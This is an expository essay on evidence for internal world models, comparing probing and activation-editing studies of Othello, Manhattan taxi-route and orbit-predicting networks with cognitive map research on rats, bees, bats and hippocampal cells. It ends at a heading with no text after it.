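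One reply is to require that a map work on new cases. When the researchers tested a map on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, it did badly. We learn little about the network from a map that has learned which activations go with which names. But some of their flexible maps did work on new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs, so the new cases have to differ from the training cases in ways that matter.

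Researchers can also restrict the map, for example by requiring it to be linear. Linear maps matched the algorithm well only late in training, roughly when the largest model learned the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and the imaginary model with the extra neuron shows that they can mislead.

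The best defence against the unrestricted-map problem is probably to run the same search on an untrained network, as researchers do with probes. If an equally flexible map succeeds there, its success on the trained network is no evidence of what that network learned. This test doesn't require researchers to decide in advance how networks store information. It also suggests that the problem is a new form of Newman's objection and has a similar answer, which is that a match is informative only if most systems would not have matched.

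### Does the test assume its conclusion?

Richens and colleagues raise a different worry, that this test may be circular. If an agent's behaviour stays coherent after someone changes its internal picture of the world, then the agent can adapt to changes of that kind. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Expecting coherent behaviour after an edit is therefore close to assuming that the agent has the model the test is meant to detect.

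But researchers can make the edit and check whether the responses are coherent. In the one-layer Othello networks, probes could read much of the board, yet editing the network's representation of the board didn't produce moves that fit the edited board. Since responses can turn out to be incoherent, a coherent response is evidence of a model. If Richens and Everitt's theorem applies, it strengthens this argument by giving a reason why coherent responses would be unlikely without a model.

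The objection is stronger in two situations. When researchers use a search to adjust an edit until the behaviour looks right, they have built the coherence in, and only the edit's performance on new cases can count as evidence. And when an edit produces nonsense, they can't conclude that the system has no model, because it may have one but use it badly, just as someone with an accurate map can still plan a poor route.

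Richens and colleagues also note that researchers usually decide which states to look for and train a probe to find them, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe, or partly in each. Their procedure avoids this problem by using only the agent's choices, but this also means it can't show how the agent makes them.

### When an edit has no effect

Suppose the crow keeps three grids of seeds and, for each square, uses the colour that at least two of them show. Changing the seed for D4 in one grid won't change the crow's calls, but making the same change in two grids will, which shows that the crow does use its seeds. So a state can represent something, and the system can use it all the time, even if a particular edit to that state doesn't change what the system does.

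Networks can mask the effect of an edit in similar ways. Makelov and colleagues point out that a network may store the same feature in several places, or have backup components that become active only when something interferes with the usual ones. GPT-2 has such backups for the task with Mary and John. Li and colleagues compare the activations that pass through a transformer to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. Each edit to the Othello network changed only the activations for the latest move, and later layers could still use those for earlier moves, so editing at several layers worked better than editing at one.

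Premise 1 is therefore safer if it refers to changing every copy the system might use. This version is harder to test, because researchers may not know how many copies there are. An edit that leaves behaviour unchanged is strong evidence against a model only if they have also looked for copies and backups and changed any they found. Even then, the state may affect behaviour they haven't measured.

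### Which edits are telling

If an edit turns D4 black after the Othello moves C4 and C3, the network should stop predicting D3, start predicting B2 and F6, and continue to predict C2, E6 and F5. A direction that merely made D3 less likely would produce only part of this result. The same edit to D4 should also affect predictions differently on other boards, depending on the surrounding discs, rather than pushing them the same way every time.

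Control is persuasive because an edit's effects depend on the rest of the represented board. One successful edit could act through a pathway that normally does nothing. But if the same editing method works for every square, and each edit has the effects expected from its content on many different boards, any such pathway would have to follow the rules about discs and lines. It would then be hard to say how it differed from a model that the network uses. The evidence from the review neuron is much weaker, because the experiment had only two settings and measured only the tone.

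Edits to states that never occurred in training are especially useful, because the network can't have memorised what follows them. They are also risky, because an edit can work by pushing activations outside the range that ordinary sentences produce, as Makelov and colleagues found with their misleading swap. These edits should therefore be judged by whether the network handles the unfamiliar state correctly, in detail, when nobody has adjusted the edit to make it do so. The Othello edits to boards that no legal game can reach met this standard.

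The impossible boards also help test whether the network represents the board or only the moves that led to it, which ordinary games can't settle. No list of moves leads to an impossible board, so past moves can't determine which moves should come next, but the rules for discs and lines still do. The network's predictions followed those rules.

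## When behaviour and internal states suggest different verdicts

Evidence from behaviour and from internal states agrees for the Othello network trained on random games, which produces legal moves and changes them correctly when its internal board is edited. The evidence conflicts for a network that produced routes for Manhattan taxis. Researchers who studied the routes concluded that the network had nothing like a proper street map, but two years later another group looked inside the same network and found one.

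### Same position, same future

A common behavioural test checks whether a network's next move is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed that this test can reveal little. They imagined a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will name a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

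Their alternative draws on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s that applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the most compact description of such a system, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, but it may be several steps long, so a test that looks one step ahead can miss the difference.

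The Othello moves C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4 reach the same position by different routes.

| First order | Legal next moves | Second order | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | C3, C5, E3 | D3 | C3, C5, E3 |
| C4, C3 | C2, D3, E6, F5 | D3, C3 | B3, C4, E6, F5 |
| C4, C3, D3 | C5, E3 | D3, C3, C4 | C5, E3 |

After one move, C4 or D3, the boards differ, but White has the same three replies on both, so a next-move test can't show whether a network distinguishes them. A two-move test can, because the boards allow different continuations. After C4, White can play C3 and Black can answer with C2. If Black opened with D3 instead and White played C3, C2 is illegal because no black disc on C4 completes the line. After three moves the boards are identical, so any continuation that is legal after one order is legal after the other.

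Vafa and colleagues turned this into two kinds of test. The compression test uses pairs of histories that reach the same state. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one history, then checked whether it gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other. A pair failed if any move fell below that threshold. The distinction test uses pairs of histories that reach different states. It measures whether the network accepts continuations that are valid only after one history, and rejects them after the other.

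They applied the tests to the two original Othello networks. They also replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones, to see whether it could finish the game without making an illegal move.

| | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression score | 98% | 0% |
| True differences between positions found | 100% | 27% |
| Games completed legally, no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
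| Games completed legally, 10% of moves replaced | 97% | 5% |

The first column fits what other researchers found inside that network. The second is harder to interpret. Experts rarely blunder, so a network that predicts their moves may give a legal blunder a probability below 1%, which lowers its distinction score even if it can tell that the move is legal. An odd move early in a game may also suggest a weak player, who would choose different moves from the same position than a stronger player would. So even a perfect predictor of human play might fail the compression test. The illegal moves after replacements are stronger evidence against an internal model, because even weak players don't make illegal moves.

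### Directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers to give directions. They generated millions of routes from taxi ride records and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route had a start, a destination and a list of compass directions such as N or SW. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

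The random-walk network did very well on the usual tests. Given new pairs of starts and destinations, it produced routes that were legal from beginning to end 99% of the time, and nearly 100% of its individual moves were legal. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection with 99% accuracy. But the network passed the compression test for only half of the states sampled. It often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same intersection, even though the destination was the same.

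The researchers then tried to rebuild the map implied by the network's routes, using 6,400 routes it generated between random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm drew real streets wherever a route followed them. It added a false street only when a move matched no real one, and placed it so that as much as possible of the remaining route made sense. On the resulting map, some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers.

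About a fifth of these routes were invalid, so the reconstructed map might have been tangled only because the model had a good map but made occasional mistakes. To check, Vafa and colleagues mislabelled moves in the same share of correct routes and reconstructed a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan than the one from the model's routes.

Finally, they forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

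| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map. The shortest-route network's behaviour alone makes this hard to dispute. The conclusion is less clear for the random-walk network, since it coped with a detour at every second move.

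The check with mislabelled moves counts against occasional errors in writing directions, but it also leaves open the possibility that the network has a good map and sometimes loses track of its position. Someone who writes "north" instead of "south" once is still on the right street when they write the next direction. A driver who mistakes one corner for another will make several moves that only make sense from the wrong corner, and the algorithm may have to draw a long false street to reach that corner.

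### Looking for the map inside

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average. The resulting direction serves as a code for that intersection. On new rides, the codes identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

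To find out whether the network uses these codes, the researchers made edits they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is just south of its destination, so it should go north. The researchers subtract the code for the taxi's current intersection and add the code for one just west of the destination. If the network now predicts "east", the edit has worked. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections where this test was possible, the edit worked in most of the scenes tested. In a sample of 200 scenes, edits with the right codes worked 93% of the time, while edits with codes for random intersections worked 8% of the time.

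A map shows how places connect as well as which places exist. Beckmann and colleagues therefore inserted the code for one intersection into a neutral prompt, added a move, and checked which of the 4,516 codes grew most. For 76.6% of nearly 9,000 streets, it was the code for the correct next intersection. So the network seems to have a transition model of the streets, as well as a state model of where the taxi is. It also keeps a running record of the taxi's position. When the researchers removed the codes for earlier positions from rides of about 30 moves, they decoded the current position with only 14.8% accuracy, down from 99.8%.

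Another part of the network encodes the direction of the destination. Without this part, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the network reached the most distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%. Making legal moves and heading toward the destination therefore depend on different internal states.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network exploits a structural correspondence, as Shea's condition requires. The networks trained on shortest routes did far worse on the same measures.

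| | Random walks | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 99.6% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually worked | 94.0% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Next intersection decoded correctly | 89.2% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| Intersections with all legal moves decoded correctly | 99.4% | 18.1% | 22.3% |

These two networks did have a compass. The first also found the true shortest route 97% of the time, so a network with a poor map can still be excellent at finding routes on familiar kinds of journey. The re-examination supports the original verdict for these networks.

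The results also depend on how researchers read the codes. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route network, a trained linear probe was better than the averaged codes at identifying the taxi's position but worse at changing it. The probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, against 53.9% for the averaged codes. Teleportation worked 20.5% of the time using the probe's directions, against 35.5% using the averaged codes.

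### How a network with a map gets lost

The random-walk network's layers compute 1,600 numbers at a time, far fewer than there are intersections, and most of the variation among the codes lies in only 244 dimensions. The codes therefore overlap. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48°, whereas codes that didn't interfere at all would be 90° apart.

Suppose the signal for the taxi's true intersection has a strength of 100. Because the cosine of 48° is about 0.67, the signal also registers as 67 for the neighbouring code, a gap of 33. If the true signal weakens to 50, the neighbour registers about 33 and the gap shrinks to 17. Half as much noise can then make the wrong intersection look stronger, and the network may choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

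Most slips do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes. A network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal move, and it can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake. Serious errors happen when the signal is so weak that the network can mistake an intersection for a less similar one, or when several wrong intersections together make an illegal move likely.

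The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions met both conditions in rides like those used for training, which typically started 9 moves from the destination. Vafa and colleagues had used random pairs of starting points and destinations, typically 32 moves apart. On such rides, 5.4% of positions met both conditions, and these positions accounted for 57% of the rides that went wrong with an illegal move. Forced detours also create these conditions by repeatedly sending the taxi away from its destination.

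The compression test had a related problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed. In every pair, the network had located the taxi at the correct shared intersection by the end of both routes, so the failures arose in the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 98% to 17%. The test is meant to show whether a network treats two histories as the same state, but for this network it also measured how hard the rest of the journey was.

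A poor network can even get a respectable compression score by making the same mistakes after both histories. Early in training, a smaller random-walk network scored 40%, although fewer than 2% of its rides followed real streets throughout.

If the network goes wrong because it loses track of its position, strengthening the signal for its true position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the code for the correct intersection after every move.

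| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides with forced detours that reached the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 52% | 69% |

The repair prevented about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves, but only about a quarter of the failures under detours. Losing track of its location therefore explains most of the network's rides with illegal moves. It may explain a smaller share of the failures under detours, although a stronger repair might have prevented more of them.

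This repair also depended on the researchers supplying the true position. That information would help a network with a good map of the streets, but it would also help one that had only a list of the legal turns at each corner. The repair shows that the position codes still work under difficult conditions. The evidence that the network represents how the streets connect has to come from the other experiments.

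### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Beckmann and colleagues draw the same kind of distinction for the taxi network. In their account, the network has learned the streets, but interference sometimes stops it from using what it has learned.

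This distinction risks excusing any failure. Someone could say that the shortest-route network also has a perfect map but fails to use it when there are detours. If every error is blamed on performance, no behaviour could be evidence that a system lacks an internal model.

The excuse is much better for the random-walk network, because researchers could check it without relying on the errors it was meant to explain. They found the codes and the streets on ordinary rides. They traced the errors to a weak position signal combined with noise, and showed when this combination would occur. They could cause illegal moves by weakening the signal and adding noise in states where the network had been right. In rides that were going wrong, strengthening the signal or removing the noise made illegal moves less likely, while random edits of the same size had little effect. The shortest-route networks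 did poorly on the same measures, so a network can give directions without scoring well on them.

Behaviour still matters. A passenger on a long journey needs a driver who won't get lost, whatever map the driver has. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a map by behaviour, so a network has done so only if it accepts every legal sequence of moves and no illegal ones. The random-walk network fails by that definition, even after the re-examination. But its incoherent routes don't establish that the map inside it was incoherent too.

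A network can also behave better than another without having a better map. Two smaller random-walk networks kept about 97% of their rides legal, compared with 91.5% for the large one, but their maps scored about the same or slightly worse on most internal measures. The main difference was that the smaller networks lost track of their position less often, possibly because they had trained for longer.

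### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A system can also behave almost perfectly and still lack the model people expected it to have. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with astronomy. Kepler could predict the planets' paths by describing them as ellipses. Newton's laws gave the same paths, but as Vafa explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Newton's ideas also carried over to new problems.

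The researchers therefore tested how a network learns a new task. They trained a transformer on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems, until its predictions of planets' positions had an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the correct forces for 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. If it had been using forces to predict orbits, this should have been enough for it to predict the forces at the remaining points, but those predictions were poor.

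With more training data from other solar systems, the network still didn't follow Newton's law, which gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to describe the network's answers. For one set of solar systems, it found that *F* was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other sets gave four other formulas. When the program analysed answers from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

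This is good evidence that the network didn't use Newton's law when it learned the new task, but it doesn't show that the network had no model of orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate arrived as one of 7,000 labels, and the network had to work out for itself which labels stood for neighbouring positions. It did so only roughly, and a linear probe on its codes for the labels recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate accurate distances.

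Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits and gave them ordinary numerical coordinates. They also varied how many past positions a network could use.

| Positions available | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse | *R*² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

The paper concludes that a network with a long memory learns Kepler's model, and one with a short memory learns Newton's. The networks that learned Kepler's model also made more accurate long-range predictions, so there was no reason for training to favour Newton's force-based model.

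These results come from probes alone, and the result for force may be less impressive than it looks. Over a short interval, the force on a planet is roughly proportional to its next position, minus twice its present position, plus its previous one. A network that predicts the next position from the last two has therefore nearly calculated the force, whether or not it represents force as such. Still, the study makes it likely that a network can fail a test for one model because it has learned a different one.

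Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained Mamba networks on Othello, then trained them further to report the full board. Even when the reported board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the real one. They suggest that networks recover only enough of the board to find the legal moves, and group together positions that have the same ones. The taxi network's codes also form groups of this kind, yet nearly every intersection within a group is distinguishable. So grouping by legal moves doesn't by itself show that a finer model is missing.

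Another result is harder to reconcile with the view that Othello networks have a model of the board. Vafa and colleagues assigned random yes-or-no labels to boards and trained networks to predict them from a few examples. A transformer that already played Othello was no more likely than one with no earlier training to give the same answer for two histories that led to the same board. Further training can draw on anything in the activations, including the order of the moves, so this result doesn't overturn the evidence that editing a network's representation of the board changes its moves. But it suggests that a network can use that representation to choose moves without relying on it to learn an unrelated task.

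### Information that a network doesn't use

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used rewards to train small language models to play noughts and crosses. They showed the models boards that no game can reach, such as one with three noughts and no crosses. Probes distinguished these boards from possible ones perfectly at every layer tested, but the models kept choosing moves as if the boards were possible.

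The study is a clear example of information that is present but unused, since probes could identify the impossible boards from the models' internal states, yet the models carried on playing. It isn't good evidence that the models lack a model of the game. As Nagar and Tan point out, nobody had trained them to object to such boards. Carrying on isn't a mistake either, because a person asked for a move on an impossible board could sensibly name an empty square, and the Othello network's correct moves on impossible boards were evidence in its favour. The probe results are also weak evidence that the models had noticed the boards were impossible, because counting the pieces is enough to identify many of these boards, and the probes worked perfectly even on a model that had not yet been trained on the game.

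The same study contains a better test of what the models use. For 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, Nagar and Tan copied activations from one board's run into the other's, at the point where the model was about to answer. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 made no difference, although probes could read whose turn it was perfectly from the middle of the network. The model may have used activations elsewhere in the prompt, which the copying left unchanged.

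Sometimes the unused information would have been useful. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained a language model to solve planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order. Picking up a block that has another on top, for example, is an invalid action. In some versions of the model, output probabilities distinguished valid from invalid actions poorly, but linear probes on the activations could tell them apart. A test based on output probabilities alone would have underestimated what these versions had learned.

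As with Othello and taxis, training on random sequences of valid actions generally led to better models of the domain than training on the best plans. This is likely because, as Emami and colleagues mention, examples of good play leave out most moves that are legal but bad, so a network that learns from them has little need to distinguish a bad move from an illegal one.

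## Cognitive maps in animals

The argument over whether the taxi network had a street map resembles one psychologists were having about rats in the 1940s. Many held that a rat learns a maze as a chain of responses, in which a cue triggers a turn and the turn brings the next cue into view. Edward Tolman thought that rats also learn how places are arranged, and in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948) he called what they learn a cognitive map.

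Some of Tolman's evidence came from latent learning, which is learning that doesn't show until the animal has a reason to use it. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. Rats that always found food at the end made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while rats that never found food improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on, and almost at once made as few wrong turns as the rats that had always found it. The third group must have learned a good deal about the maze during the ten days without food. But they may have learned only which turns lead to dead ends, which takes no knowledge of the layout.

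### The sunburst maze

To test whether rats knew the layout of a maze, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained them to cross a platform and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to some food. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. The researchers then blocked the runway and added 18 straight paths that fanned out from the platform, one of which led almost exactly to where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves (2026) report in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* that 19 of the 53 rats that made a choice (36%) took this shortcut, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

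The scoring may have contributed to the result, because the researchers did not count choices of six shorter paths that led away from the food. A rat that chose one of these got a second choice. The rats also explored several paths before choosing one, and took three and a half minutes on average.

Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce the result. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 47 experiments with rats, monkeys and people, including the original, and grouped the experiments by the path the subjects preferred.

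| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the blocked training path | 32% |
| No clear preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| A path with no special feature | 13% |
| Towards or away from a cue such as a light | 6% |
| One of the outermost paths | 6% |

Duvelle and Grieves found no single feature of the original experiment that explains its unusual result. Critics have usually attributed the result to the lamp, since a rat could reach the food by walking towards the light. But in a circular version of the maze, where one path led straight to both the food's location and a light, most rats chose paths next to the training route, which led away from both.

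The failures are also poor evidence that rats lack a map. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) put people in a virtual version of the maze. Without a distinctive cue near the goal, participants didn't favour the shortcut. Yet groups that rarely took it pointed to the goal from the platform as accurately as the group that took it most often. They knew roughly where the goal was and still chose other paths. A rat may also have reasons to explore when it has just found its usual route blocked and the room suddenly looks different.

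### What counts as a cognitive map

Some of the disagreement about cognitive maps is about the term itself. Dhein (2023) quotes descriptions of the cognitive map that range from "an unwarranted exercise of anthropomorphism" to "one of the most important neuroscientific results in recent decades". Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later readers misread even Tolman's article.

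*Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021) lists three features of a cognitive map in the strong sense: it represents distances and directions, combines different kinds of spatial information in a single representation, and relates places to each other independently of where the animal is. An animal with such a map can work out a course between any two places on it. In the weakest sense, which the psychologist Charles Gallistel has defended, a cognitive map is any record of the geometry of the surroundings that an animal uses to plan its movements, so a memory of one fixed route would qualify.

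Other definitions fall in between. Suppose an animal's nest is 30 m south of one food site and 40 m west of another. An animal with a route-based map knows that both paths meet at the nest, so it can get from the first site to the second by walking 70 m. An animal with a map in the strong sense can walk 50 m straight there. Most researchers have therefore treated novel shortcuts as the test for a map.

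Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?*, argued that a shortcut is evidence of a map only if researchers can exclude three simpler explanations:

1. The animal has travelled the route before.
2. It is using path integration, which means keeping track of its own movements to work out where it is relative to its starting point.
3. It recognises familiar landmarks from a new angle and moves towards them.

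For example, James Gould reported in 1986 that honeybees flew directly between two feeding sites they had previously visited only from the hive. Other groups either couldn't reproduce this or did so only when the bees could see prominent landmarks near the other site. Bennett found no study of any species, including humans, that excluded all three explanations, and recommended that researchers stop using the term "cognitive map".

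The second exclusion is more debatable than the others. Path integration amounts to adding up steps. If the animal moves a distance *d*ᵢ in direction θᵢ on its *i*th step, its position relative to the nest is

(*x*, *y*) = (Σ *d*ᵢ cos θᵢ, Σ *d*ᵢ sin θᵢ).

An animal that stores this pair of numbers for each food site can find a shortcut by subtraction. If the numbers are distances east and north, the sites in the example are at (0, 30) and (40, 0), so the shortcut from the first to the second is (40, −30), or 40 m east and 30 m south. Desert ants can do something equivalent. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* describes field experiments in which ants walked in channels that hid every landmark and still took new shortcuts between familiar feeding sites. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that bumblebees can keep several such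 vectors in long-term memory and recall one at a familiar place to get home.

Bennett excluded path integration because it requires no memory of landmarks, and a cognitive map was supposed to be a powerful form of landmark memory. But an ant that compares two stored positions is using internal states whose relations match the distances and directions between real places. It therefore has an internal model, though one with very few places in it, even if it fails Bennett's test for a cognitive map. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* calls a collection of such stored positions a vector map, an intermediate case that doesn't put the whole area into one frame of reference.

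### Honeybees with the wrong time

If researchers catch a honeybee as it leaves a feeder for the hive and release it elsewhere, it often flies in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder. When it fails to find the hive, it changes course and flies more or less directly home. The bee may be consulting a map, but Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, modelled insect navigation with an artificial neural network that had only separate memories of landmarks and no map. On this kind of account, the bee remembers the distance and compass direction home from each landmark. If one familiar landmark is stored with "200 m east, 100 m north" and another with "100 m east, 300 m north", a bee that sees both flies the average, 150 m east and 200 m north, without needing to know how the landmarks are related to each other.

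Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) devised a test to separate the two explanations in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*. Bees take compass directions from the sun and use an internal clock to allow for its movement across the sky. The researchers anaesthetised bees for six hours, which made their clocks run late. Bees relying on remembered compass directions should then be misled all the way home, whereas bees with a map that relates places to the terrain should be able to find their way once they start using it.

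In the first experiment, the release site had no prominent landmarks. Untreated bees set off on an average bearing of 322° and treated ones on 24°, so the treatment seemed to have shifted their compass. After they discovered their mistake, both groups found the hive about equally often. In the second experiment, a line of bushes was visible, and both groups headed along it towards the hive almost from the start.

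| Bees that got home | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 11 of 13 | 19 of 24 |
| Second experiment | 7 of 8 | 10 of 12 |

With so few bees, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect. Cheeseman and colleagues calculated that the first experiment's results fitted the hypothesis of no effect 3.54 times better than one that allowed any effect up to a devastating one. The results fitted it only 1.05 times better than the hypothesis that the treatment lowered the success rate by at most 20%, so they barely favoured either. However, among the bees that got home, the researchers also found no difference in the time or distance flown after the initial mistake. This is good evidence against the idea that the bees relied entirely on remembered compass directions.

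The bees may not have used a map. In *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (2014), Cheung, Collett and colleagues replied that insects can also steer without a compass, by matching views. The insect stores what it sees when it faces the right way. Later it turns until its present view differs as little as possible from the stored one, then flies forward. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline around the site and compared the view from the feeder with the views from two of the release sites. For both, the best match pointed roughly towards the hive.

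Those two sites are from the second experiment, where the line of bushes was visible. In the first experiment, the skyline was too low for bees to make out, so they would have had to match patterns on the ground, which the reconstruction left out. Cheung and colleagues also suggested that the anaesthetic may have erased the bees' memory of the way home without shifting their compass. At least 8 of the 24 treated bees in the first experiment initially flew towards where the feeder had been, which was also the direction expected if their compass had shifted.

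Both sides accept that landscape features guided the bees home, but they disagree about whether the bees had a single record of how those features are arranged or many separate views. Finding the hive is a poor test of this, because a forager has seen it from many directions on its early flights. A flight between two places other than the hive would be harder to explain by stored views.

### Fruit bats tracked from their first flight

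Egyptian fruit bats visit several fruit trees in a night, so they make many flights between places other than home. In *Cognitive map–based navigation in wild bats*, Toledo, Shohami and colleagues (2020) tracked 172 of them in the Hula Valley in Israel. *How does the bat find the tree?* (Shohami, 2021) explains that the team counted a flight as a shortcut if a bat flew directly between two places that it had previously reached only from elsewhere. Of more than 9,000 recorded flights, 397 were shortcuts. They were as straight as the bats' other flights, some of which covered more than 20 km.

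Harten, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The ontogeny of a mammalian cognitive map in the real world*, tracked 22 bat pups from their first flight outdoors, so that no pup could have learned a route before the researchers attached its tracker. The pups took shortcuts, and when released in places they had never visited, bats often flew straight home.

| Did the study exclude this explanation? | Bees | Adult bats | Bat pups |
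|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier travel | No | Only since tracking began | Yes |
| Path integration | Yes, for the last part of the flight | Mostly | Mostly |
| Familiar landmarks from a new angle | No | Not completely | Not completely |

Miller doubts that the pups used path integration, because many of their shortcuts neither began nor ended at the roost. The experiments with ants seem to weaken this argument, since a bat with stored vectors could also find its way between two trees. The releases in new places are better evidence, because a bat carried to a new site did not fly there and so cannot work out its position from its own flight.

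Landmarks are harder to rule out. According to Tel Aviv University's *Bats navigate just like humans*, the pups learned to navigate by looking for large, distinctive structures such as the Azrieli Towers. A bat could fly to a familiar tower and look for its tree from there, but Shohami points out that an animal going from landmark to landmark would probably zigzag. To fly straight to a tree far from any tower, the bat must use the towers to work out a direction, which is much closer to using a map. But it could also get a direction by matching panoramas, as the bees may have done. The bat studies therefore nearly meet Bennett's conditions, and they provide much stronger evidence for a cognitive map than the sunburst maze does.

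### Place cells and grid cells

Neuroscientists have also looked for the map in the brain. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that each fired mainly when the rat was in a particular area. These neurons are called place cells, and the area where a cell fires most is its place field. In 2005, a group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in a neighbouring region. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor.

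Several grid cells with different spacings can together show where an animal is, which a single grid cell can't do. Suppose a rat is on a track 150 cm long. Cells with a spacing of 30 cm show that it is 10 cm past one of their firing points, so it could be at 10, 40, 70, 100 or 130 cm. Cells with a spacing of 50 cm show that it is 40 cm past one of theirs, so it could be at 40, 90 or 140 cm. Only 40 cm fits both. Because the spacing is regular, the code could also help an animal work out distances between places.

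To decode position from place cells, researchers first measure each cell's average firing rate *f*ᵢ(*x*) at every place *x*. They then count how many times *n*ᵢ each cell fires during a short period τ. If the cells fire independently and at random around their average rates, the probability that the animal is at *x* is

P(*x*|*n*) ∝ P(*x*) Π [*f*ᵢ(*x*)^*n*ᵢ exp(−τ*f*ᵢ(*x*))],

where the product runs over all the recorded cells. For example, suppose one cell fires on average 8 times a second at the west end of a track and once a second at the east end, while another fires twice a second in the west and 6 times in the east. If the first fires three times in half a second and the second fires once, and both ends were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the rat is in the west is about 97%.

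The decoder works like a probe, so its success doesn't show that the rat uses the information. Muir and Taube recorded head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way, in rats in a small sunburst maze. The cells' preferred direction changed by less than one degree on average between training and test, yet the rats chose the shortcut in only one of 16 tests. A working sense of direction wasn't enough to get them to the food. Duvelle and Grieves note that nobody seems to have recorded place cells in this maze. They expect that many would have changed their place fields when the maze changed shape, which would have left the rats without a stable map.

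Place cells can fire for places other than the one the animal is in. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from rats that had paused before running to a remembered food site. They decoded brief sequences of activity that tended to trace a path from the rat's position to the goal, often the path it then took. A state that only responded to present surroundings couldn't trace a path to a remembered goal. We would expect such sequences if the rat had a model it could consult before moving, although they don't by themselves show that they guide its choice of path.

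Hippocampal cells also represent things other than places. *Natural switches in behaviour rapidly modulate hippocampal coding* describes recordings from four fruit bats that flew in pairs through a long tunnel. Neurons that tracked a bat's own position when it flew alone also began to reflect its distance from the other bat when the two were about to pass each other, which researchers would have missed if they had decoded only position.

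### Changing the activity of place cells

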